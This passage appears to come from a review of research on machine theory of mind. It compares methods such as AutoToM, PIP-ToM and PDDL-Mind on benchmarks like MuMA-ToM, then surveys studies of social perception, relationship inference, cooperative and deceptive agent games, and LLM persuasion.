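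Zhang and colleagues give the example of Kavya, a florist who sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles the petals without her knowing, and she starts arranging a bouquet with the roses. The question is whether she believes they are fresh or damaged. AutoToM's first model contains only her observations and beliefs. It is unclear from the story whether she noticed the damage, so the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, slightly too low.

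AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. A florist with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so her action is now evidence of what she believes. The probability that she thinks the roses are fresh rises to 0.97, and the entropy falls to 0.135. With three mental variables, the score is −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so AutoToM stops.

The threshold is not very demanding. With three mental variables, one of two answers meets it with a probability of about 67%. One of three needs about 80% if the other two are equally probable. But the three-way tie that a single-agent model produces over Sarah's book has an entropy of 1.099, which doesn't meet the threshold, so AutoToM would go on to try other variables.

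This score rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. If a poor model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, AutoToM accepts it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable. Still, on captioned versions of the food-truck scenes, its probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o's own probabilities.

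### What the search gains, and what it needs

With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, 5 points more than LIMP. Its main advantage is that it does well on a range of tests. It averaged 82.4% across five, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the best average of the reasoning models, 74.2%, although it scored a point higher than AutoToM on MuMA-ToM.

Choosing which moments to consider also improved AutoToM's scores. When Zhang and colleagues made it always use the whole history, its score on MMToM-QA fell from 83.0% to 76.2%, and it used more than five times as many tokens. When they gave it only the last moment, its score on HiToM, the test with nested beliefs, fell from 72.5% to 44.5%.

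AutoToM also needs a capable language model. Liao and colleagues ran it with two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and it scored 37.8% and 30.1% on MuMA-ToM. Both scores are more than 10 points below the same models' scores when they answered directly. AutoToM relies on its language model even more than LIMP does, because the model also has to choose the variables and suggest their values.

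On HiToM, AutoToM also used far more tokens per question with the small models (225,000 with one and 323,000 with the other) than with GPT-4o (12,000). This is likely because the small models' vague estimates rarely make any answer probable enough for AutoToM to stop.

### Facts a character never saw

Zhang and colleagues describe a mistake that adding variables doesn't prevent. Kofi, a chef, puts peanut butter in a soup. An apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. AutoToM inferred that Kofi believed the soup contained tomato paste, because it assumed he had seen the tomato paste. When a user pointed out that this wasn't in the story, AutoToM changed its answer to peanut butter.

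PIP-ToM, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps a separate store of evidence for each person to prevent such mistakes. An event goes into someone's store only if they saw it, heard it or did it themselves, and each entry includes its source. In one scene, Mark looks for a salmon in the stove and several cabinets, but it is in the microwave, which he never opens. His store contains the failed searches but nothing about the microwave, so he knows some places where the salmon isn't, and the microwave is one of the places it could still be. A method that uses the whole event record may instead infer that he believes the salmon is in the microwave.

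To test the stores, Liao and colleagues adapted 50 stories from HiToM. In each, a person sees an object in one place, and the object is then moved to one of two other places. The person either sees the move or misses it, so each story has four versions. The right answer about the person's belief is the new place if they saw the move, and the original place if they missed it, wherever the object went. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with GPT-4o as the language model throughout.

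| Method | Where the object is | Where the person thinks it is | Belief right in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100 | 57.0 | 6 |
| AutoToM | 99 | 57.5 | 18 |
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 100 | 61.0 | 12 |
| PIP-ToM | 100 | 98.5 | 96 |

Nearly every answer about the object's real location was right, so losing track of the object can't explain the low scores for beliefs. Without separate stores, PIP-ToM got every belief right when the person had seen the move but only 22% when they had not. In all 78 of its mistakes in the unseen cases, it gave the object's real location, as three-year-olds do when they go wrong about Sally's marble. GPT-4o alone also often failed to update beliefs that should have changed, since it was right about both versions with a *visible* move in only 42% of the stories.

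This is strong evidence that the stores do what Liao and colleagues designed them to do, but the test suits them very well because a person's access varies only in whether they witness one move. GPT-4o was also more than two years old by then. On its own, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 95% of HiToM's questions about one person's belief, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, so a newer model would probably need much less help.

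Facts a character never saw can also mislead a method in less obvious ways. Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions that PIP-ToM answered correctly with its stores and incorrectly without them. In 76 of them (63%), the mistake seemed to involve something the character could not have known. The method gave the real state of the world as the character's belief in only 22 of these. In 37, it used an unseen event, such as a later outcome, to explain what someone did. In the other 17, it connected an answer with the wrong object, place or action. The sample contains only questions on which the stores had helped, so these figures don't show how common such mistakes are in general.

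### One remark, two uses

Knowing who heard a remark doesn't settle what the remark is evidence of. In the main example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he looks there and finds nothing. The remark belongs in both of their stores, but it has a different use in each:

- For Kevin, it is a report from Jessica. It may lead him to believe that the magazine is in the cabinet, and it explains why he looks there.
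- For Jessica, it is an action that may reveal her motive. If she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, she was probably trying to help. If she believed it was on the table, she was probably misleading him.

The remark does not count as a fact about where the magazine is in either store. Kevin's discovery that the cabinet is empty goes into his store, and into Jessica's only if she was there to see it.

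PIP-ToM applies such distinctions through rules. It turns each possible answer into a claim that specifies whose mind it is about and whether it concerns a belief, a goal, a social goal or a belief about another's goal. The type of claim determines how PIP-ToM uses four kinds of evidence: what people perceived, what they did, what they said, and what one person could know about another's mind. It then adjusts the language model's estimates:

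$$L' = \min(1,\; L \times \Phi)$$

$L$ is the original estimate of how likely a piece of behaviour is under the claim. The factor $\Phi$ (phi) is above 1 if the evidence supports the claim, below 1 if the evidence contradicts it, and exactly 1 if the evidence is missing or unclear. For the effect of a remark on the listener, $\Phi$ can be 0.01, 0.08, 1.00 or 1.08. A remark can therefore almost rule out a motive but raise its score by at most 8%.

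Suppose Jessica believes the magazine is on the table. GPT-4o rates her remark that it is "in the cabinet" as equally natural for a helper and a hinderer, because it is an ordinary thing to say. The tabulated estimates and the choice of factors are invented, and the priors are equal.

| Jessica's social goal | GPT-4o's estimate | Posterior before adjustment | Factor | Posterior after adjustment |
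|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Hindering | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Acting independently | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Liao and colleagues describe the adjustments as heuristic, and the results may not be accurate probabilities. The factors express the researchers' understanding that people who knowingly send someone to the wrong place aren't helping. PIP-ToM no longer relies on the language model for this, which may be why it works much better than AutoToM with small models. It scored 85.1% on MuMA-ToM with Qwen3-VL-8B and 83.9% with InternVL3.5-8B.

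The rules mattered most for social goals. The table shows PIP-ToM's scores on MuMA-ToM with GPT-4o when Liao and colleagues removed either component.

| Version | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| Without separate stores | 96.0 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Without claims and evidence rules | 86.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 80.3 |

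Removing the rules lowered the score on social goals by nearly 17 points, while removing the stores made no real difference. This makes sense because the social-goal questions usually state what the speaker knows, so the hard part is working out what the remark reveals. Scores on questions about one person's belief about another's goal depended on both the rules and the stores. Without the rules, the overall score was about the same as AutoToM's.

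However, the rules are not enough by themselves. Liao and colleagues also tested a version that answered directly from the rules wherever it could and used unadjusted inverse planning for the rest. It answered every question about beliefs about another's goal directly from the rules, but only 76.0% of those answers were right, compared with 96.7% for the full method. It could answer only 34 of the 300 questions about social goals this way.

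### Keeping a stricter record

Yi and colleagues took a simpler approach with PDDL-Mind, the program they used when they found that GPT-4o does much better with a checked record of events. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for describing possible actions to planning programs. PDDL-Mind recognises seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. Each has conditions that must hold before it can happen and effects that follow.

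GPT-4o translates the story into a starting state and a list of these actions. An ordinary program then carries them out in order, skips any that are impossible, and records what each person has seen and heard. Finally, GPT-4o answers the question from this record. The process calls the language model three times, compared with about 35 times for AutoToM on MuMA-ToM.

Without the check on actions, the score drops by about 9 points to 79.6%. But a strict check can also cause errors. In one MMToM-QA scene, GPT-4o labelled a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container. The program therefore rejected David's action of opening it as impossible, and the final record contained no cabinets that he had looked into.

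UserHarness, from Qian and colleagues, gives the language model even less freedom. The model translates the story into facts, and fixed rules then update each person's beliefs and reject any answer that contradicts them. The model checks the reasoning and answers by itself only when the rules can't decide. When Qian and colleagues let the models overrule the result, the average score fell for every model they tried this with, because much of the reasoning the models rejected was correct.

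The table compares the methods' percentage scores on MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues give PDDL-Mind's overall score as 88.8%, but their scores for the three types average 88.0%, the figure Liao and colleagues use.

| Method | Language model | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
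| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | 88.7 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| UserHarness | GPT-5.4 | | | | 95.9 |

With GPT-5.4, PIP-ToM is clearly better than people at inferring beliefs about another's goal. It is 5 points worse than people at inferring social goals, though a difference this size could be due to chance.

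PDDL-Mind has no special rules about motives, so it is surprising that it scored 92.0% on social goals and beat PIP-ToM. Once GPT-4o had a reliable record of where the magazine was and what Jessica had seen, it could apparently recognise most lies without further help. The result may not carry over to every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PDDL-Mind scored only 82.2% on social goals, though apparently on just 90 questions.

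### General methods or fitted to the tests?

AutoToM is the most general of the four methods, since it uses the same procedure on all five tests and has no rules written for a particular kind of scene. It also has the lowest score on MuMA-ToM. The others do better partly because researchers gave them more information about what can happen in these stories. Yi and colleagues tested the effect of this information by having GPT-4o, rather than researchers, write PDDL-Mind's action rules. The method's score then fell from 88.8% to 78.9%, slightly below AutoToM's.

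UserHarness seems the most closely fitted to MuMA-ToM. The language model adds only about 2 points to the rules' score, and the choice of model hardly matters. UserHarness got 37 of the 900 questions wrong with GPT-5.4 and 40 with Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that had failed when used in LIMP. The remaining mistakes probably come mostly from the rules.

One of these rules is to infer a speaker's motive from whether the message guides the listener to the right place. It would give the wrong motive for Mary, who wanted to mislead John but sent him to the beer by accident.

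On BigToM's more varied stories, the fixed structure had no clear advantage. Qian and colleagues' ledger prompt did better than UserHarness with all eight models they tested both ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the prompt scored 92.2%, compared with 82.8% for UserHarness. But some of the prompt's instructions look tailored to BigToM's questions, such as those about when a person would carry on with a task instead of searching again.

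PIP-ToM is somewhere in between. It uses the same ranges of factors on all three of its tests. When Liao and colleagues made the factors weaker or stronger, its score on MuMA-ToM with GPT-5.4 changed little, staying between 93.1% and 95.2%. However, it uses separate rules to interpret each kind of question, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may need new rules and factors. They also haven't tested how errors in the event record affect its answers.

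The main ideas behind these methods hold well beyond the tests. People know only what they have perceived, worked out or heard from others, and a statement can be false. PDDL-Mind's seven actions also raised GPT-4o's score from 45.3% to 78.5% on FanToM, a test about conversations that people join and leave. But the way the methods decide who perceived what may not carry over. In a simulated apartment, being in the room is usually enough to perceive what happens there, while a real person in the room may be looking at a phone and miss it.

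To test generality more fairly, researchers could freeze all four methods and then run them on scenes with new kinds of events. Jessica might point at the cabinet, leave Kevin a note, or say truthfully that she saw the magazine there this morning when she knows someone has since moved it. PDDL-Mind would have to express each of these as one of its seven actions. PIP-ToM would have to treat a true statement as potentially misleading. AutoToM has no fixed rules of this kind, but it would depend entirely on its language model to interpret the events.

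### How much does the structure still add?

PIP-ToM adds less to a language model's score as the models improve. On MuMA-ToM, it adds about 36 points to the scores of the two small models, 29 to GPT-4o's and 9 to GPT-5.4's, partly because GPT-5.4 already gets 85% right without it and has less room to improve. The gain falls much less steeply when measured as a share of mistakes, since PIP-ToM eliminates about 70% of the small models' mistakes, 80% of GPT-4o's and 63% of GPT-5.4's.

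Even the figure for GPT-5.4 is uncertain, because it depends on how well the model does unaided. Qian and colleagues got a lower unaided score with their own prompt, which makes UserHarness appear to add 20 points. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the strongest models of late 2026. If those models get about 95% right unaided, MuMA-ToM can no longer show whether the extra structure helps them.

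Other tests leave more room for improvement. On MMToM-QA, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 76.5% alone and 95.5% with PIP-ToM. Most of the gain came from questions like the one about Karen and the oven, in which someone opens a container and takes nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash got only 2 of these 75 questions right alone, and 74 with PIP-ToM. Guessing between the two options would have got about half right, so the model alone must have been making the same mistake almost every time. GPT-4V had done about as badly on these questions in 2024.

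## Do the results hold outside simulated household questions?

Everyday life is more complicated than the short household scenes in MuMA-ToM. Several people may be talking, their motives may be neither kind nor unkind, and an observer may have to act on a guess about them instead of choosing a multiple-choice answer. Researchers have studied all of these complications, but mostly in separate experiments with different models.

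### Real conversations

*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 multimodal models on video of real people. Some clips come from cameras that people wore during conversations, and others show groups playing games like Werewolf. The 8,116 test questions cover who is speaking, whom they are speaking to, whom they mean by "she", and how these change during a clip. The questions don't cover motives, but an onlooker who can't answer them has little chance of working out why someone said something.

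The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the main tasks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, and for Gemma 4 12B, a small model that anyone can download.

| Questions about | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 12B after training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | 70.7 | 25.8 | 56.2 |
| Whom they are speaking to or about | 74.5 | 27.7 | 54.6 |
| Changes during the clip | 46.9 | 32.9 | 70.7 |
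| All main tasks | 66.4 | 28.4 | 59.2 |

Gemini 4 Argon detected only 14% of the changes in which people stopped addressing the person wearing the camera and began addressing someone else, compared with 25% of changes in the opposite direction. It also tended to classify the wearer as part of the conversation, and did so in 101 of the 150 examples where the wearer was not taking part.

Mistakes like these would undermine any method that keeps track of what each person has heard. If Jessica told Kevin where the magazine was but a model attributes the remark to Tom, it may identify the wrong person as lying. Gemini 4 Argon matched a remark to the right speaker about 69% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would match all three remarks in a three-remark exchange to the right speakers only about a third of the time.

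These results don't show how far the models are behind people, because Du and colleagues compared the models only with each other. People probably find most of the questions easy, since reviewers checked all the answers against the video. But the trained version of Gemma 4 12B beat Gemini 4 Argon by 24 points on questions about changes during the clip. Some of Gemini 4 Argon's mistakes may therefore come from not knowing how the annotators applied their categories, such as when they counted a moment as background. Training helped much less with recognising speakers. Another small model, D-ORCA-8B, gained less than 6 points on each of two tasks that involve matching remarks to people, and it was still more than 30 points behind Gemini 4 Argon on both.

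### What vision models miss in a three-second clip

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on simpler social judgements, using 250 silent clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as how large the scene was, whether the people were facing each other and whether they were acting together. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from the internal representations of more than 350 models.

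Many vision models predicted people's ratings of scene size about as well as people agreed with each other, but they predicted ratings of actions and social interaction poorly. Language models that read captions of the clips better predicted whether people were acting together. This comparison favours the language models, because people who had watched the clips wrote the captions. The best models of each kind may also perform similarly. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports that the best caption-based model scored 70.4% at predicting which videos people would judge to be socially alike, and the best existing video model 68.5%.

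Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, suggest that vision models lack a clear representation of where people are and which way they are facing. They reduced each of the 250 clips to 12 numbers giving each person's position and direction in three dimensions. These numbers predicted people's ratings almost as well as the positions of 45 points on each person's body did. The 45 points predicted ratings of whether the two people were facing each other better than 99% of the vision models did, and ratings of whether they were communicating better than 76% did. Position and direction were much less useful without depth. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models raised their average correlation with people's ratings by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communicating.

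This fits the earlier finding that SocialGNN, which represents who is touching what, could recognise friendly and hostile behaviour. But the body positions had a statistically significant advantage over the vision models only on the facing rating. Qin and Isik also expect that judging intentions takes more than position and direction. For example, Jessica would probably face Kevin whether or not she was lying to him. Most of the models in these studies are specialised vision networks, so the results may not apply to general-purpose models like Gemini 4 Argon.

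### Three agents in Minecraft

In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three AI agents, Jack, Jane and John, play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The agents had to make something together, such as two boats. In 15 of the 35 tasks, Jane secretly tried to delay the others, for example by talking about irrelevant things.

SoMi-ToM has two sets of questions. For the first, a model took the role of one of the agents partway through a task and answered questions about what materials it or another agent had. For the second, the model was given a recording and answered questions about what the group was trying to make, who had made the first item of a certain kind, or what a particular agent had done. Twenty-one people answered a sample of questions from both sets. The table compares the results, in per cent, with the 2024 results on MuMA-ToM.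 GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scored highest of the models on both sets.

| Test | People | Best model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM (two people) | 93.5 | 56.4 | 37 |
| SoMi-ToM, in the role of an agent | 90.0 | 59.5 | 31 |
| SoMi-ToM, watching a recording | 93.3 | 82.9 | 10 |

So for models of roughly the same age, the gap was not wider with three agents. But the questions are easier in one important way, because none of them asks whether Jane is helping or hindering. The recordings also have subtitles that show the conversation and whether each action succeeded, so a model can get much of the information it needs from text. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score in the role of an agent by 24 points, though it had lowered the model's score on MuMA-ToM. It probably helped here because working out how many planks someone has left takes arithmetic.

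When an agent announced that it would collect three logs and then found only two, models often counted three. A model that treats a stated plan as a completed action could also easily misjudge the motives of someone like Jane, who might promise to fetch wood and then be slow to do it.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Du and colleagues show whether the gap between people and models in judging *motives* is wider in groups or on real video. To test this, researchers would need to show people and current models the same videos and ask both why the people in them acted as they did.

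### The cost of sharing a burrito

Real people also have relationships, which MuMA-ToM's scenes leave out. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who buy one burrito and take turns biting into it. An ordinary inverse-planning model would infer that both wanted some burrito and that sharing was efficient. Most people would also infer that they are a couple or close friends, because colleagues would feel awkward doing this.

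Chen and colleagues add that awkwardness to the cost of an action:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \text{effort}(a) + \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

The second term is discomfort. Risk measures how much the action exposes two people to each other, whatever their relationship, and $I$ is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (most formal) to 1 (closest). γ (gamma) sets how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. At $I$ = 0.5, discomfort is half its maximum if γ = 1 and a quarter if γ = 2. The model weights each part of the formula, subtracts the cost from the value of what the pair would get, and makes actions with higher totals more probable, as in other inverse-planning models.

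Suppose that eating the burrito is worth 3 to the pair. Biting into it takes no effort but has a risk of 4, while cutting it with a knife takes some effort and has no risk. Walking away is worth 0. Let γ be 1, and let $I$ be 0.1 for a formal pair and 0.9 for an intimate one, so the discomfort of biting is 3.6 for the formal pair and 0.4 for the intimate one. With these invented figures and equal priors, seeing a pair bite into the same burrito gives the following results.

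| Situation | Likelihood if formal | Likelihood if intimate | Posterior for intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife is nearby (effort 1) | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| The nearest knife is far away (effort 3) | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| The knife is far away and they are very hungry (eating is worth 5) | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Sharing is strong evidence of a close relationship when the two people could easily have avoided it. It is weaker evidence when the alternative was a long walk or both people were starving, since even colleagues might then put up with some awkwardness.

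Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people. Participants read short stories about pairs of people and made judgments before and after learning what the pair did. Some participants knew the relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food, and others did the reverse. In four of the experiments, participants also had to infer how hard it would have been to take the less intimate option.

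Participants' answers followed the pattern in the table. They also reasoned in the other direction, from a pair's actions to its desires and circumstances. When a formal pair shared food, participants took this as stronger evidence that the two wanted it. When an intimate pair didn't share, participants took this as stronger evidence that they didn't want the food, since sharing would have been easy for them. When a formal pair bit into the same burrito, participants were more inclined to think no knife was nearby.

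The researchers compared the full model with one that left out discomfort. The table gives the full model's correlation with people's average changes in opinion, and the highest correlation one could expect given how much people agree with each other.

| Stories | Full model | Highest expected | Model without discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with the relationship known | 0.991 | 0.997 | Gives nearly the same answer for every relationship |
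| Food, with the relationship unknown | 0.987 | 0.997 | Can't infer the relationship |
| Other kinds of exposure | 0.988 | 0.996 | Can't make use of the relationship or infer it |

A third model included discomfort but not desire or effort. It correctly inferred intimacy from sharing, but its inferences did not change when people were hungry or knives were far away. All three models used the same list of alternative actions, with the same ratings of risk and effort, so the differences in their results come from their formulas.

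The stories in the last row involve acts such as borrowing a lip balm, sharing a sleeping bag or letting someone use an unlocked phone. The researchers estimated the weights from the food stories alone, and the model still had a correlation of 0.977 with people's judgements of these stories. This is good evidence that the discomfort term covers more than a dislike of other people's saliva.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because they are between averages over 16 stories, and averaging hides mistakes about particular stories. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues also added a rule that gives some alternative actions more weight when people judge relationships or physical circumstances. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may see nothing intimate about eating from one dish. The experiments are weak evidence of how well AI systems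 judge relationships, because the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only listed and rated the possible actions, and the conclusions came from the formula.

### Motives beyond helping and hindering

Intimacy is different from wanting someone to do well. Two colleagues may care a lot about each other's success and still not want to share a burrito. If one of them fetches a knife, she isn't helping or hindering the other in any useful sense, but she isn't acting independently either, because she wouldn't have fetched it if she had been eating alone.

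An observer who considers only helping, hindering and acting independently will therefore misread some ordinary behaviour. Suppose the book on David's desk is his diary, and it falls on the floor. Sarah sees it and leaves it there. She may not care, or she may want him to lose it. But she may also want to help, and leave the diary there because she feels she doesn't know him well enough to pick it up.

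Chen and colleagues think a complete account would need to include both a person's concern for others and the expectations that come with a relationship. Their model can't represent Sarah's situation, because it treats two people as a single planner with shared goals. It also can't represent someone who shares a burrito reluctantly because the other person insists.

People also help for different reasons. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses two lists of motives from psychology, one of 8 broad needs, such as safety and belonging, and one of 16 desires, including status, honor, vengeance and acceptance. A woman who finds a colleague's book for him might want acceptance or status, and she would count as helping either way.

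Their test has 16,092 questions about 1,000 illustrated stories, and the right answer can change as a story develops. In one, a woman sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. At that point, curiosity is a reasonable explanation. Two pictures later, the phone shows a photograph of several people, and the better explanation is that she feels isolated and misses her family.

Of the eight multimodal models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best score for partly correct answers, 55.0%. It scored almost as well, 54.0%, with text and no pictures. No model found the exact set of motives more than 39.2% of the time. The three people who labelled the motives agreed fairly well, so the answers are not arbitrary. But deciding whether Debbie's motive is belonging or self-actualization depends partly on learning the psychologists' categories. Also, none of the eight models is among the strongest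 available now.

### Helping with the chores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AutoToM's inferences about what someone wants are good enough for a helper to act on. In a simulated apartment, one agent did a chore such as setting the table, and a helper tried to speed it up without being told the goal. AutoToM used the first agent's actions to keep updating a list of possible goals and their probabilities.

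In one example, Alice opens the fridge and closes it again without taking anything. At each point, AutoToM assigns its best guess about her goal a probability of only about a third, and the helper does nothing. Later, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.81 to her wanting a plate and a fork on the table, and the helper goes to get a fork. People in Kumar and Steyvers's block game also waited until the goal was fairly clear.

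With AutoToM's estimates, the helper sped up the work by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% with GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% with random guesses. So better inferences can make a large practical difference. But the experiment doesn't show that a system that infers goals well can also act on them well, because AutoToM only estimated the goal. The first agent's goals were also purely physical, so the helper never had to account for kindness or deceit.

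### Giving a clue and taking one

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) had models do the whole task themselves. In its test, MOSAIC, two agents are in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. Only the first agent knows which. Over ten rounds the agents can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and in three of the rounds they can also talk. At the end, the box nearest the second agent opens.

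In half of the games, the first agent is supposed to help the second find the money, and in the other half they are rivals. The instructions also vary whether the first agent should consider what the second would infer from its behaviour. A rival who doesn't consider this should walk straight to the money and reveal where it is, while one who does should lead the other agent to the empty box.

Yan and colleagues tested 13 models in 200 games each, and 11 of them were vision-language models. None of the 11 did reliably what the instructions implied, and telling them to consider the other agent's mind made no consistent difference. They failed at two points:

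- Most of the first agents gave no clear clue. Their movements and gaze didn't point consistently to either box, and some models hardly moved at all.
- When the clues were clear, the second agents ignored them. With InternVL3.5-14B, the first agent moved and looked towards the money in the cooperative games, but the second agent's choice of box had almost no relation to this. Several other models mostly chose the same box whatever happened.

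PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a hand-built model of other agents' minds, succeeded at both. Yan and colleagues scored how closely the second agent's choice followed the first agent's gaze and movement, on a scale from −1 (always doing the opposite) to 1 (always following). With PCM-LLM, the score was 0.90 when the first agent was a naive rival and −0.44 when it was trying to deceive. Training two of the InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's individual actions made them worse at cooperating, perhaps because a single step towards a box means little without the plan behind it.

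This is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and behaviour than the title suggests. None of the measures tests whether a model had the right beliefs about the other agent, so a model that failed may never have made the right inference. It may also have had trouble finding its way around the room. With InternVL3.5-8B, the first agent gave better clues in cooperative games when the picture of the room was removed. No people played the game. None of the vision-language models had more than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not generalize to models like GPT-6.2 Astra.

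### Changing someone's mind

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of people and a model in this kind of task. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target knows five of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

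The persuader has to be selective about what it tells the target. Suppose it wants proposal A, and the target currently prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C reduces safety, which it dislikes. But if it also learns everything good about B, it will choose B, so telling the target everything always fails.

In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others, the persuader had to ask or guess. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only if the new facts gave it a reason to. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers had assigned them. In the third, people used their own values. The table shows the success rates of human persuaders and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, in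 per cent.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | People | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29 | 6 |
| Program | Shown | 22 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34 | 51 |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37 | 43 |
| People with their own values | Shown | 54 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 did much better than people when it could see the target's mind and much worse when it couldn't. Its score of 6% with the target's mind hidden was no better than chance. It did ask questions, an average of 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. Its main problem seems to have been stating too many effects, 5.3 per game when the target's mind was hidden, while people stated 2.5.

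With human targets, o3 no longer did worse than people. It clearly did better when it could see the target's mind, and the two differences in the hidden conditions could be due to chance. It now asked only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment when the target's mind was hidden. Moore and colleagues suggest that the human targets volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask, and that rhetoric may have worked on them.

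The second experiment offers little evidence that rhetoric misled people. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. People made the same choice 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, a better one 19% of the time, and almost never a worse one. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people may have been willing to do the persuader a favour. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people valued, so rhetoric had more ways to influence their choices.

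The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. Moore and colleagues dropped more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values. o3's 94% success rate is 17 successes in the only 18 games that remained.

### Are answering and acting one ability?

Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand how beliefs and desires cause choices, whereas o3 relies more on learned associations. For example, a model could pass the test about Sally's marble by learning that people look for things where they last saw them, but that would not help it decide what to ask a stranger. The researchers accept that o3 may also have failed for other reasons, such as poor planning over several steps or difficulty with a target that volunteers no information. Most human persuaders also failed against the program.

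The difference between the hidden and shown conditions is more informative than the overall scores. o3 could usually work out what to say when it had the facts about the target's mind, but it failed when it had to obtain those facts and hold back until it had them. The questions in MuMA-ToM resemble the shown condition because they state what Jessica knows and leave one thing to infer. A high score on MuMA-ToM is therefore some evidence that a model could use such facts in a conversation, but much weaker evidence that it would identify which facts it was missing.

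In people, too, the ability to judge social situations does not always carry over to action. The three-year-olds who could identify the helper slightly more often than chance did not reliably choose the more helpful rock when it was their turn to help. The human persuaders did no better against the program when they could see its knowledge and values, which suggests that a lack of information was not their main difficulty.

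o3 came out in April 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks that require planning, so the newest ones may do well in the hidden condition. A more direct test would give one model both jobs in the same scene. Researchers could ask whether Jessica is misleading Kevin about the magazine, and then have the same model advise Kevin where to look, without reminding it of its answer. If it identified the lie but still sent him to the bedroom cabinet, its failure would clearly lie in using what it had inferred. They could then withhold what Jessica knows and see whether the model asks.
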